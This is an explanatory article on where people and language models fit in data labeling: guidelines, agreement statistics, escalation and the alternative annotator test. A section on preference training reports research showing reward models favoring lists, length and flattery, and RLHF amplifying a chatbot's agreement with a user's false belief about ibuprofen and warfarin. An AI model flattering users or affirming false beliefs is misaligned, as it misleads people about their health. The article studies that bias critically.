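# Where to Keep Humans in Model-Assisted Data Labeling

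## How labels are made and how they train a model

Data labeling means attaching judgments to data, such as a category to a news article, a grade to an exam answer, or a verdict on which of two replies is better. Researchers use the labels to measure things, and developers use them to train computer programs. Crowd workers, students and hired experts used to do nearly all of this work. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of it because they are fast and cheap. Developers now have to decide which parts they can hand to a model and which still need a person.

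In one example, a user on the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for back pain. Answer A says no in two sentences, names the risk of bleeding and suggests calling a pharmacist. Answer B is a friendly list of seven tips for back pain, with the bleeding risk in the fifth. Someone has to record which answer is better. The two answers and the recorded choice make up a preference pair. Developers use many thousands of these pairs to train the next version of the chatbot through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

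### From guideline to audit

Before anyone labels the pair, somebody writes a guideline that defines "better" for the labelers. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) measured how such instructions affect agreement between labelers. They split 60 people into three groups and had every group mark the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Labelers who answered from personal feeling agreed 73.9% of the time on average. A short definition of hate speech did not help (72.5%), but detailed guidelines raised agreement to 93.7%. The detailed guidelines got people to consistently apply one view of hate speech, which was chosen by whoever wrote them.

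First drafts of a guideline usually have gaps. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which several people label the same documents in a pilot, the team measures their agreement, and it rewrites the passages that caused disagreement. Labelers who join later practice on a reference set, a collection of items with trusted human labels. The paper then runs the same cycle with a language model as the trainee. A model can also draft the guideline or a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an answer. Somebody still has to make and answer for decisions such as whether a chatbot should put caution ahead of completeness.

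Next the team chooses which items to label, since nobody can label every conversation. Models already do a good deal of this work. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set of legal answers, people with legal training wrote rubrics, and a model scored candidate answers wherever no fixed rule could. The benchmark's team then built pairs of answers whose scores were clearly different but which were not trivially easy to judge. This saves effort but leaves fewer close calls. Imran and Zaman (2026), in *OLAF*, warn of a related danger, that a model screening a large collection before people see it can drop rare but important items, such as an unusual drug interaction.

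Then a human or model labeler reads the two answers and chooses between them. The interface in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) shows human labelers the query, the answers, some reference notes and a model-written analysis of what the user wanted. They score each answer separately on points such as factual grounding and safety before comparing the two. The model's analysis may therefore influence their judgment.

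Human preferences also vary from person to person and over time. In *MedSonor* (2026), a project on medical assistants that process audio, six physicians compared answers with the model names hidden and the order shuffled. Any two of them made the same choice 59.6% of the time, counting a tie as a separate choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Both samples are small, but a model that matches one person's preferences 70% of the time may match them about as well as that person's own repeated judgments do.

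In the review stage, a person checks the labels, and the result depends heavily on what the reviewer has already seen. A blind label is one a person gives before seeing any model's answer. A suggested label is one a model fills in and a person then accepts or changes. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), the model GPT-6 Astra Pro sorted 60 errors into categories, and three people then examined and confirmed every label. The paper rightly calls this "unanimous human confirmation" and does not count it as a study of independent agreement, since three people sorting the errors blind might have disagreed about the categories.

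Suppose two physicians prefer Answer A and a third prefers B. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language-processing papers report their human labeling, lists the usual ways to handle such disagreement: a majority or weighted vote, a ruling by an expert or an extra labeler, discussion until everyone agrees, or keeping the split as two-thirds for A. Some teams delete the item instead. *Omni-Reward* (2025) removed 15% of its samples because labelers reached no consensus, and *LegalRewardBench* keeps only pairs on which the human checker agreed with the automatic score. Deletion makes the data cleaner, but it also makes the model look better than it is, because it removes the pairs on which a person would have overruled the model.

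A model can also settle disputes over labels. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), a project on clinical trial documents, a model judges labels produced by people and models. Experts take over when the model has low confidence, and they also check a random sample of its work.

In a random audit, people label items drawn at random, regardless of the model's confidence in them. This can catch mistakes that the model makes with full confidence, which a check of uncertain items would miss. But auditors can share the labelers' biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that labelers who share working conditions may all be biased in the same way, so checks based on agreement don't remove the bias. If labelers at the end of a long shift favor whichever answer is quicker to read, auditors on the same shift will probably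 favor it too.

### Five ways to divide the work

Across these stages developers combine people and models in five main ways, and many pipelines mix them.

The cheapest option is to let the model label alone. Imran and Zaman list the main risk as a supplier changing the model behind the same name without anyone noticing. Good results on one task are also weak evidence that a model will do well on the next. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) compared physicians with language models that grade the outputs of other models, using five sets of medical cases. On some sets, the best model agreed with physicians as much as physicians agreed with each other, but no single model did so on all five. Claude was the harshest grader on one set and the most lenient on another.

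Alternatively, the model can suggest labels for a person to review. A person then approves every final label, but *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found in its experiments that people's labels moved toward the model's suggestions.

Escalation reserves human time for uncertain items. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a simple version. A small judge model labels every item and reports its confidence. If the confidence reaches a threshold, the label stands. Otherwise, the item goes to a stronger judge, which does not see the first label. In that paper the stronger judge is another model, but a physician could take that role. The team sets the threshold using a labeled sample of around a hundred items.

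Escalation relies on the model's confidence being low where it makes mistakes. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested a pipeline that used the raw confidence of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and aimed for 85% agreement with people. On two of the four datasets, no run met the target. The researchers also trained a confidence estimate for the purpose, and it did far better, so the problem was the raw confidence rather than escalation itself.

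A fourth arrangement corrects the model's total without changing its individual labels. Suppose a model marks 10% of 10,000 chatbot answers as unsafe. A person labels a random sample of 500 and marks 12% as unsafe, where the model had marked 9%. The model's rate was 3 percentage points too low in the sample, so the better estimate for the whole collection is 13%. The correction doesn't identify which of the other 9,500 labels are wrong, a serious limitation if those labels will be used to train a model.

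Finally, a person can write the rules and have the model apply them. *CALICO* (2026) turns an expert's codebook, the document that defines each category, into prompts that the expert can read, revise and keep in numbered versions. Constitutional AI and rubric rewards use the same idea in training, where a model grades answers against written principles or criteria. The person has a large influence at the start of the process, so a gap in the rules affects every item they cover.

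### Facts, readings and preferences

How well any of these arrangements works depends on what the label records. Some labels record a checkable fact, such as whether ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for someone on warfarin. If two labelers disagree about it, at least one has made a mistake. Other labels record an interpretation of a text, such as whether Answer B warns the user clearly enough. Careful readers can differ on this, and a better guideline may help them agree. Still others record a preference or value, such as whether a curt warning is better than a long, friendly list. People may go on disagreeing about this even after they have all the relevant facts.

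*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 judgments in which physicians marked whether a chatbot's answer met a stated criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, mostly those with borderline answers. Differences between individual physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in the marks, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was due to the particular case or to noise. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Some apparent conflicts of expert opinion therefore come from questions that leave out what a doctor would have asked. A team can fix those questions, but the improvement is likely to be small because this factor accounted for only about 3% of the variance.

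Preference labels also raise the question of whose preferences should count. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates three roles for labelers. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them at will. They may supply evidence, either about a fact, where expertise matters, or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority to decide, which comes partly from being a random or representative sample of the public. Coyne advises developers to break a judgment into parts and choose the labelers' role for each. For the warfarin pair, physicians could judge the bleeding risk and a cross-section of the public could judge the tone.

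Coyne writes about human labelers, but the scheme also applies to models. A model can copy a designer's judgments, and it might predict well what most people think. But it is not a member of the public, so on this account it has no standing to decide on the public's behalf, however accurate its predictions are. Anyone who wants to replace people in preference labeling has to say whether those people were providing information or taking part in the decision.

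### Agreement beyond chance

Most studies that compare model labelers with human ones report how often the two agree, and the raw percentage can mislead badly. Suppose a person and a model each read the same 100 comments and each mark 10 as toxic, but only 5 comments are marked by both. Their raw agreement is 90%, because they also agree on the 85 comments that neither marked, even though they disagree on half of the comments each called toxic.

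| | Person: toxic | Person: not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Model: toxic | 5 | 5 |
| Model: not toxic | 5 | 85 |

They gave the same label to 90 comments, so the observed agreement $P_o$ is 0.90. But two labelers who each marked 10 comments at random would also agree most of the time, simply because most comments get "not toxic" from both. Both say "toxic" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both say "not toxic" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the chance agreement $P_e$ 0.82. Cohen's kappa, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, defines it, is the part of the agreement above chance divided by the most that anyone could have achieved above chance:

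$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A model that marked nothing as toxic would also match the person's labels on 90 comments, but its kappa would be 0.

Krippendorff's alpha instead starts from disagreement. It divides the share of labels that actually conflict, $D_o$, by the share that would conflict if people labeled at random, $D_e$, and subtracts the result from 1. Here that gives 1 − 0.10/0.18, or about 0.45. In a simple case like this one, the two measures give nearly the same value. Alpha also works with any number of labelers, with missing labels, and with graded scales where a one-point disagreement should count less than a four-point one.

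Agreement scores in real studies are lower after the correction. In the hate speech experiment, which used a version of kappa for more than two labelers, 72.5% agreement under the short definition corresponds to a kappa of 0.15, and 93.7% under the detailed guidelines corresponds to 0.78. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians marked answers to medical questions as correct or not. They agreed 84.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.612 and an alpha of 0.598.

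Kappa can be misleading when almost every item belongs to one category. In one check for *PairPref* (2026), one labeler accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. This doesn't mean the labelers were guessing. With only one rejection, kappa is based on very little information, so readers need to see the raw counts beside it.

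Social scientists often ask for an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. By that standard, the 0.701 in *Omni-Reward* supports only tentative conclusions, though the paper calls it substantial. James notes that researchers dispute all fixed cut-offs. The type of judgment also matters. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), individual physicians reached kappas of 0.64 to 0.81 on criteria about matching evidence and 0.48 to 0.69 on criteria about applying it. The figures for matching evidence are imprecise because they rest on few positive labels.

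Agreement also doesn't measure whether labels are correct. Two labelers who share the same wrong belief about warfarin get a perfect score of 1. And when labelers are meant to represent a range of views, low agreement isn't a sign of bad work, as Coyne and Röttger et al. both point out.

### From a choice to a behavior

Developers rarely feed preference pairs straight into a report. They train on them, and this is where a small habit among labelers can grow. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out the standard method. Developers first train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score $r$. The Bradley–Terry formula connects the scores to the labelers' choices:

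$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the reward model gives Answer A a score of 1.5 and Answer B a score of 0.5, it predicts that a labeler will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same result. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty over many pairs small.

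The scores then train the chatbot. Its training rewards high-scoring answers and penalizes it for drifting from its starting point, and a number β sets the weight of that penalty. In the ideal case the chatbot ends up giving each answer $y$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y) \times e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}(y)$ is its probability before training. A small β means a weak penalty and a hard push toward high scores. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model, but they learn from the same pairs through the same formula.

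*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from a widely used set of preference data. When only one of the two answers contained a list, labelers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. If we assume the answers were otherwise equally good, the reward model learns a score gap of ln(0.655/0.345), about 0.64, in favor of lists. With β at 1, a chatbot that starts out using lists in half its answers ends up using them in 65.5%, matching the labelers. With β at 0.5 it ends at 78%, with β at 0.25 at 93%, and with β at 0.1 at 99.8%. These last three cases show amplification, in which the trained model favors one side more strongly than its labels did.

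Real training is messier, and lists may often be the better answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested preference models on pairs that differed mainly in format, and the models chose the list 89.5% of the time. These were different pairs, so the rise from 65.5% to 89.5% is not a clean before-and-after comparison. People liked the lists in these pairs too. Jargon and vagueness are more worrying, because the reward models went against the human majority in more than half of the pairs that tested them.

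Favoring longer answers is an older example of this type of habit. Research reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found that longer answers are chosen too often in preference data. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues reproduced most of the gains from RLHF in their three settings with a reward based only on length. Conflicting labels may make the problem worse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reported that reward models trained on a mix of pairs expressing opposite preferences tended to pick up accidental patterns such as text format. A plausible reason is that opposite preferences about content cancel out, while a shared preference about format remains.

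Suppose the warfarin user had written, "I'm sure a few ibuprofen are fine." *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes when training makes a chatbot more likely to agree with such a false belief. In this analysis, light training raises agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough to raise it. If the chatbot already corrects the user every time, there is no agreement for training to amplify.

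For each of many prompts that contained a false belief, they then had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Generating more candidates and keeping the top-scoring one made agreement with the false belief more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

These formulas treat labels the same way whether a person or a model made them, so a model's habits can affect training just as a person's can. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from written rules or from models, which might not inherit the biases of human labelers. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the models they tested favored flattery more than people did. The three model judges, all from 2025 or earlier, chose the flattering version of an answer about 75–85%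 of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

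## How often models label as people do

In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) made an early case for letting models label data. They gave ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) the same written instructions as trained research assistants and crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The tasks included deciding whether a tweet was about content moderation and which of fourteen policy frames it used. Across 6,183 tweets and news articles, ChatGPT matched the research assistants about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did. Each ChatGPT label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the crowd price.

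The result is narrower than the title suggests. The paper scored accuracy only on texts where two research assistants had agreed, which left out the hardest ones. The crowd workers were also a weak comparison, since they agreed with each other on only 56% of labels. On the simplest task, a yes-or-no judgment of relevance, ChatGPT's accuracy ranged from 59% to 83%. The paper reports "intercoder agreement" of 91% to 97% for ChatGPT and 79% for the research assistants. But the ChatGPT figure compares two runs of the same model, and a model that misreads a tweet will often misread it the same way again.

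### Two large re-tests

Two later projects each took 14 published political science studies and had newer models label the texts again. They reached nearly opposite verdicts.

Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu (2025) used 15 models to relabel data from earlier studies. In a thread about the paper, Yang (2025) wrote that agreement with the original labels was "pretty low" and that the new labels often changed a study's conclusions. A reader's notes on the paper, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025) — LLM Annotation Evaluation*, give alphas of 0.12 to 0.41 between models and the original labels, and 0.16 to 0.69 between pairs of models. A companion note, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*, reports that the result changed sign or statistical significance in 37% of cases. These numbers are second-hand, and Yang's thread confirms only their direction.

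Even if these figures are exact, they are hard to interpret. The original labels came from people in some studies and from older, specially trained classifiers in others, so a low alpha may partly reflect the older classifier's mistakes. The 37% should also be compared with the rate for a second team of human coders, who would overturn some conclusions too, especially those that only just reached significance.

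Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, supplied the missing human comparison. They chose their own 14 studies, drew 100 texts from each and asked one yes-or-no question per study, such as whether a text contained negative campaigning. Three people and 13 models worked separately from the same codebook. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. All except Mistral 7B agreed with the people about as much as the people agreed with each other:

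| Mean alpha | Between people | Between people and models (without Mistral 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies where people agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies where people agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The human figures are low, and even 0.61 is below the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. The three coders were the paper's authors, all doctoral students, and they worked without training or discussion so that they would have no information the models lacked. The paper acknowledges that a trained team would probably agree more. So the result shows that recent models match careful but untrained readers, which is weaker than showing they match experienced coders. But in three studies that had usable human labels of their own, the authors found no sign that those labels differed from theirs more than theirs differed from one another.

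Models also tended to match people less often on texts that people disagreed about. For each text, the researchers set one person's label aside and checked whether the other two people agreed. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, models matched the held-out label on about 89% of texts when the other two people agreed and 66% when they split. With yes-or-no labels, if the other two split, the held-out label must match one of theirs, which makes it the majority label. So on texts that divided people two to one, models chose the majority label about two times in three.

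Better instructions helped both groups, as they had in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues. The team rewrote the codebook for one study, on whether officials discussed an adversary's domestic politics, with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Alpha between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the people. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions.

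The two projects conflict less than their headline results suggest. The three coders in Nakamura and colleagues reached an average alpha of only about 0.45 with each other across that project's 14 studies. An alpha of 0.41 between a model and someone else's labels is close to this human average, though far below the usual standard of 0.80. The comparison is rough because the studies differ, but it suggests that much of the low agreement in the 2025 project came from vague tasks and old labels, and that a model's alpha means little without a human alpha for the same texts.

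### Tasks that suit models and tasks that don't

Models have done best where the text, or common knowledge about it, contains what the labeler needs. *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2026) describes using models to place political parties on scales for topics such as immigration and the environment. The placements typically correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with surveys of experts, close to the correlation that two separate expert surveys would have with each other. A high correlation shows that the model orders the parties much as experts do, but it would be just as high if the model placed every party two points too far to the left.

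*Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* compared GPT-4, a 2023 model, with human coders at naming a politician's party from a single social media message. GPT-4 was more accurate in all 11 countries, and it was right 93.4% of the time on American messages. The answers could be checked against the politician's actual party, so accuracy didn't depend on anyone's reading of the message.

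The contrast is sharper in software research. Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, gave models ten tasks that people had already labeled. These are the mean alphas for six of them, using the three strongest models in the study, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2023 or 2024:

| Question for the labeler | Between people | Between people and models | Between models |
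|---|---|---|---|
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Does a variable's name fit its value? | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Is this summary of the code accurate? | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Is the summary concise? | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Does a sentence express a cause and effect? | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Did a code change fix the problem a tool had flagged? | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

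The models had alphas of about 0.2 with people on the last three tasks, but for different reasons. People hardly agreed with each other about whether a summary was concise, so there was little for a model to match. They agreed strongly about whether a change had fixed a flagged problem, but the models still agreed poorly with them. Only two people labeled that task, on 200 examples, but the gap is too wide for the small sample to explain. Today's models are far better at software work, so this failure may not last.

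On seven of the ten tasks, the researchers could replace one person's ratings with GPT-4's without a statistically significant change in overall agreement, but they advise against replacing everyone. As a cheap screening test, they suggest having several models label the data and letting a model stand in for one person if the models' alpha with each other exceeds 0.5. In their data, models that agreed with each other on a task usually agreed with people too. The exception is the conciseness task, where alpha was 0.74 between models and 0.21 with people. Models can agree because they share a habit or a mistake, so a comparison with human labels is still necessary when their agreement is high.

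Building a database of news events requires several kinds of judgment in sequence. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models identify which articles described the same event and then extract its details. The models found seven times as many true matches as a simple method based on word counts, but the researchers still judged them far from able to replace experts. Experts who received the extracted details kept 60% of them and finished that step in 25% less time. Because the experts were reviewing suggestions, the 60% is not a clean measure of the models' accuracy.

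Hate speech labeling has produced some of the lowest agreement between models and people. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models from 2024 and early 2025 on English and Spanish posts. The best, Mistral Nemo, reached a kappa of 0.30 to 0.34 with the human majority. Llama 3.1 8B and a small DeepSeek model scored close to zero. People agreed more closely with the consensus of their fellow labelers, with average kappas of 0.47 to 0.84.

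But the test put the models at a disadvantage, because the prompt didn't define hate speech and each model had to answer with a single word, even the DeepSeek model, which its makers had trained to reason before answering. The results show that a small model with a one-line instruction labels hate speech poorly, but they are little evidence of how a large model with a detailed codebook would do. The same labels were more useful for ranking hate speech detectors. Piot and colleagues got an order similar to the one from human labels.

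Newer models have closed much of the gap on some tasks. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, Haman (2026) tested 59 mostly inexpensive models on ContentBench, a set of 1,000 short posts about research. Each post was praise, criticism, sarcastic criticism, a question or a statement about procedure. As of September 2025, the best models agreed with the reference labels 97–99% of the time and could label 50,000 posts for a few dollars. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that Gilardi and colleagues used, agreed with the reference labels 79.6% of the time on the half of the posts that covered all five categories.

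These percentages measure how well cheap models reproduce the judgments of expensive ones on clear cases, not how well they agree with a team of human coders. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and those two and Claude Opus 4.1 labeled them. Haman kept a post only if all three gave the same label, then checked every label himself. His review of earlier research lists areas where models did badly, including languages with little online text, legal reasoning and notes on human cultures. In that last area, they did badly even on features that human coders agreed about.

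Larger models label more reliably, but only up to a point. According to the notes on the 2025 political science project, labels become more reliable at about 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Nakamura and colleagues likewise found that medium and large recent models performed about equally well. Past that level, agreement scores may not show further improvement, because even a perfect labeler can't agree closely with people who contradict each other.

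### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for deciding whether a particular model can replace human labelers on a particular dataset. It checks whether the model's labels match those of a group of people about as well as one member's labels match the others'. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items.

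Suppose three physicians and a model each mark the same 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. The physicians all agree on 80 answers, and the model disagrees with them on 12 of those. On the other 20, one physician disagrees with the other two. Physician 1 dissents on ten answers, and the model sides with the majority on eight of them. Physician 2 dissents on six, and the model sides with the majority on five. Physician 3 dissents on four, and the model sides with the majority on two.

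Begin by leaving out Physician 1. For each answer, ask whether the model or Physician 1 better matches the remaining two physicians. The model does on eight answers, where Physician 1 stood alone and the model joined the others. Physician 1 does on the 12 answers where the model contradicted everyone. The other 80 are ties. Since a tie counts for both sides, the model does at least as well as Physician 1 on 88% of answers, written $\rho_{\text{model}}$, and Physician 1 does at least as well as the model on 92%, written $\rho_{\text{person}}$. Then repeat this for the other two:

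| Left out | Model closer | Physician closer | Tie | $\rho_{\text{model}}$ | $\rho_{\text{person}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician 1 | 8 | 12 | 80 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Physician 2 | 5 | 12 | 83 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Physician 3 | 2 | 12 | 86 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Every physician does better than the model, but the test makes an allowance, ε, for the money and effort that a model saves. The model wins against a physician if the data show, with statistical confidence, that

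$$\rho_{\text{model}} > \rho_{\text{person}} - \varepsilon$$

Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.2 when comparing a model with experts, 0.15 with skilled labelers and 0.1 with crowd workers. With 0.2, the model has to beat 0.72, 0.78 and 0.75. A t-test on the item-by-item differences gives p-values of about 0.0003 for Physician 1, 0.001 for Physician 2 and 0.003 for Physician 3. All three wins remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Under the decision rule, a model may replace human labelers if it wins against at least half of them, so this model passes.

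With an ε of 0.1, the model would win against nobody. The same labels would justify replacing the three people if they were physicians but not if they were crowd workers, because the test assumes that expert time is worth more. That's reasonable when comparing labeling costs, but mistakes in expert work often have serious consequences too. The paper allows researchers to choose another value if they can justify it, and lists the consequences of mistakes as one consideration. In its experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

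The model in the example passes even though it contradicted a unanimous panel on 12 of 80 answers, and it would still pass if all 12 were dangerous answers that it had marked as safe. Disputed answers also have little effect on the result. With three physicians and two possible labels, whenever the two remaining physicians disagree, the model and the left-out physician each match exactly one of them, so they tie.

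Calderon and colleagues ran the test on six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and ten datasets. On four datasets, nearly all the models passed. On two others, which asked experts to compare chatbot conversations and to rate summaries, no model passed at first. After the researchers added worked examples to the prompt, at least one model passed on the summaries, but still none passed on the conversations. Within a dataset of skin lesion photos, models passed on questions about color but struggled with questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical. A team that tested only the overall score would have missed this difference, so it makes sense to test each question separately.

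### When the model may be the better labeler

So far people's labels have been the standard, though they contain mistakes too. Suppose two physicians each label 75% of answers correctly and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 62.5% of answers (0.75² + 0.25²). A model that never made a mistake would match either physician only 75% of the time, so a reader who took one physician's labels as the truth would conclude that the model was wrong on a quarter of the answers.

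Expertise doesn't always remove this problem. Nakamura and colleagues asked five specialists to label 20 texts each from two of the studies. Half were texts on which the models had agreed most, and half were texts on which they had agreed least. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second. The sample is small, but it suggests that some disputes come from the text or the codebook, and that hiring a better-qualified person won't settle them. The project also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the three coders less than the models did. For a team choosing between a recent model and anonymous online workers, the evidence now favors the model on most tasks of this type.

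The case is different when the label is supposed to describe a group's opinion. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asks when models can be "superior annotators of human perspectives". For example, suppose 70% of a community would call a comment offensive, and a team wants to estimate that share. One randomly chosen member's yes or no amounts to an estimate of 100% or 0%, with an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. A model that estimates 60% has a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01. The average of $n$ people's answers has an expected squared error of $0.21/n$, so the team would need 21 people to match the model.

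Few projects pay for 21 labels per item, and a model that is off by 10 points can still be more accurate than the usual panel of three. But adding people to a panel reduces its error, while rerunning the model doesn't reduce the model's error. If the model underestimates offense by 10 points on every comment about one minority, the average over thousands of those comments will also be 10 points too low. The team can tell whether the error is 10 points or 40 only by asking enough members of that community about some of the comments. Coyne's point about standing also applies, however good the estimate is.

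### What an agreement score leaves out

Most agreement studies compare the model with one label per item, often a majority vote. HateXplain, one of the English collections in the hate speech study, has three human labels for each of 20,109 posts. By the paper's counts, the labelers split on about 31% of the posts. The majority label reduces each split to a yes or no. This does no harm if the dissenting labeler misread the post, but if the dissenters mostly belong to the group that a post insults, it discards the labels of the people who may understand the post best. A model's high agreement with the majority doesn't show which of these cases applies. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a model that always predicts the majority vote is the best possible labeler by their measure.

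One remedy is to keep the uncertainty in the final result. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of 1,000 speeches describe climate change as a security threat. 200 clearly do, 700 clearly don't, and 100 could reasonably go either way. Nakamura and colleagues' method counts the 100 first as all no and then as all yes, and reports that the share lies between 20% and 30%. It finds candidates for the ambiguous group without having people read every text, by looking for texts on which several models disagree. People then check a random sample, which is essential because the models may all misread a text in the same way and make it look clear. When ambiguous texts are common, the range can become too wide to be useful, though it may accurately reflect what the codebook can measure.

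Uncertain human labels also make it easier for a model to look as good as a person. In one of the 14 studies, about emotive language in parliament, the three coders agreed on 53% of labels and their alpha was −0.02, slightly worse than chance. A coin toss would match each coder half the time, almost as often as the coders matched each other. Lopsided labels can have a similar effect. When experts rated summaries for consistency in the data that Calderon and colleagues used, they gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral 7B looked better than every other model on this question because it also gave mostly top scores. Yet across the whole dataset, its ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.12, the lowest of the six models. Before accepting that a model is as good as people, a reader should therefore check how well the people agreed and whether the labels varied enough to tell good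 labelers from bad ones.

An average can hide a weakness in one category. In the balanced half of ContentBench, the 59 models had a mean accuracy of 86% over all five categories. On average, they correctly identified 93–96% of the posts in four of the categories but only 52% of the sarcastic ones. In one sarcastic post, the writer claims to be "deeply impressed" by a teaching method that raised exam scores by 0.8 points out of 100, and 48 of the models labeled it as genuine praise. A researcher who used one of those models to measure how critical scientists are of each other's work would count some of the harshest criticism as praise.

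Errors concentrated in one group of people can do more damage than a larger number of random errors. Yang and Wang (2026) showed this in *Benchmark Illusion* with 10,000 simulated patient records. Half of the patients took a new antibiotic, and the labeler had to mark which records mentioned a side effect. The drug's true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0. A labeler that got 15% of the labels wrong at random produced an estimate of 0.62. Another was 93.6% accurate overall but missed 25% of the real side effects among patients on the new drug and only 1% among the rest. Its estimate was 0.37. A third was 93.8% accurate with the opposite pattern, and its estimate was 1.43.

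The 0.37 results from missed cases among patients on the new drug. Under the simulation's settings, about 50% of these patients and 30% of the others have the side effect. Missing a quarter of the cases among patients on the drug lowers their measured rate to about 38%, while the rate for the others stays near 30%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 8, so the drug looks much safer than it is, even though more than nine in ten labels are correct.

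The results of real studies are similarly sensitive to the choice of model. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), an audit that Haman reviews, found that changing only the model or the wording of the prompt can alter a study's conclusions. Yang and Wang re-analyzed research on Russian state television, in which human coders had found that officials were more likely to get credit for good economic news. Labels from some models reproduced this result, but with labels from others, officials appeared more likely to be blamed for bad news.

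The researchers also had eight models re-score pupils' essays from a trial of a reading program in 30 American elementary schools. The program's effect on writing was 0.44 with the human graders' scores, but smaller with every model's scores, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. Agreement with the graders didn't predict which model would come closest to the human result. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders', at 0.73, gave a fairly modest effect, while the largest came from a model with a correlation of 0.65. To find out whether a model marks down the pupils who took the program, a researcher needs human scores for essays from both groups to compare the model's errors in each.

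## Measurements of mistakes that models share

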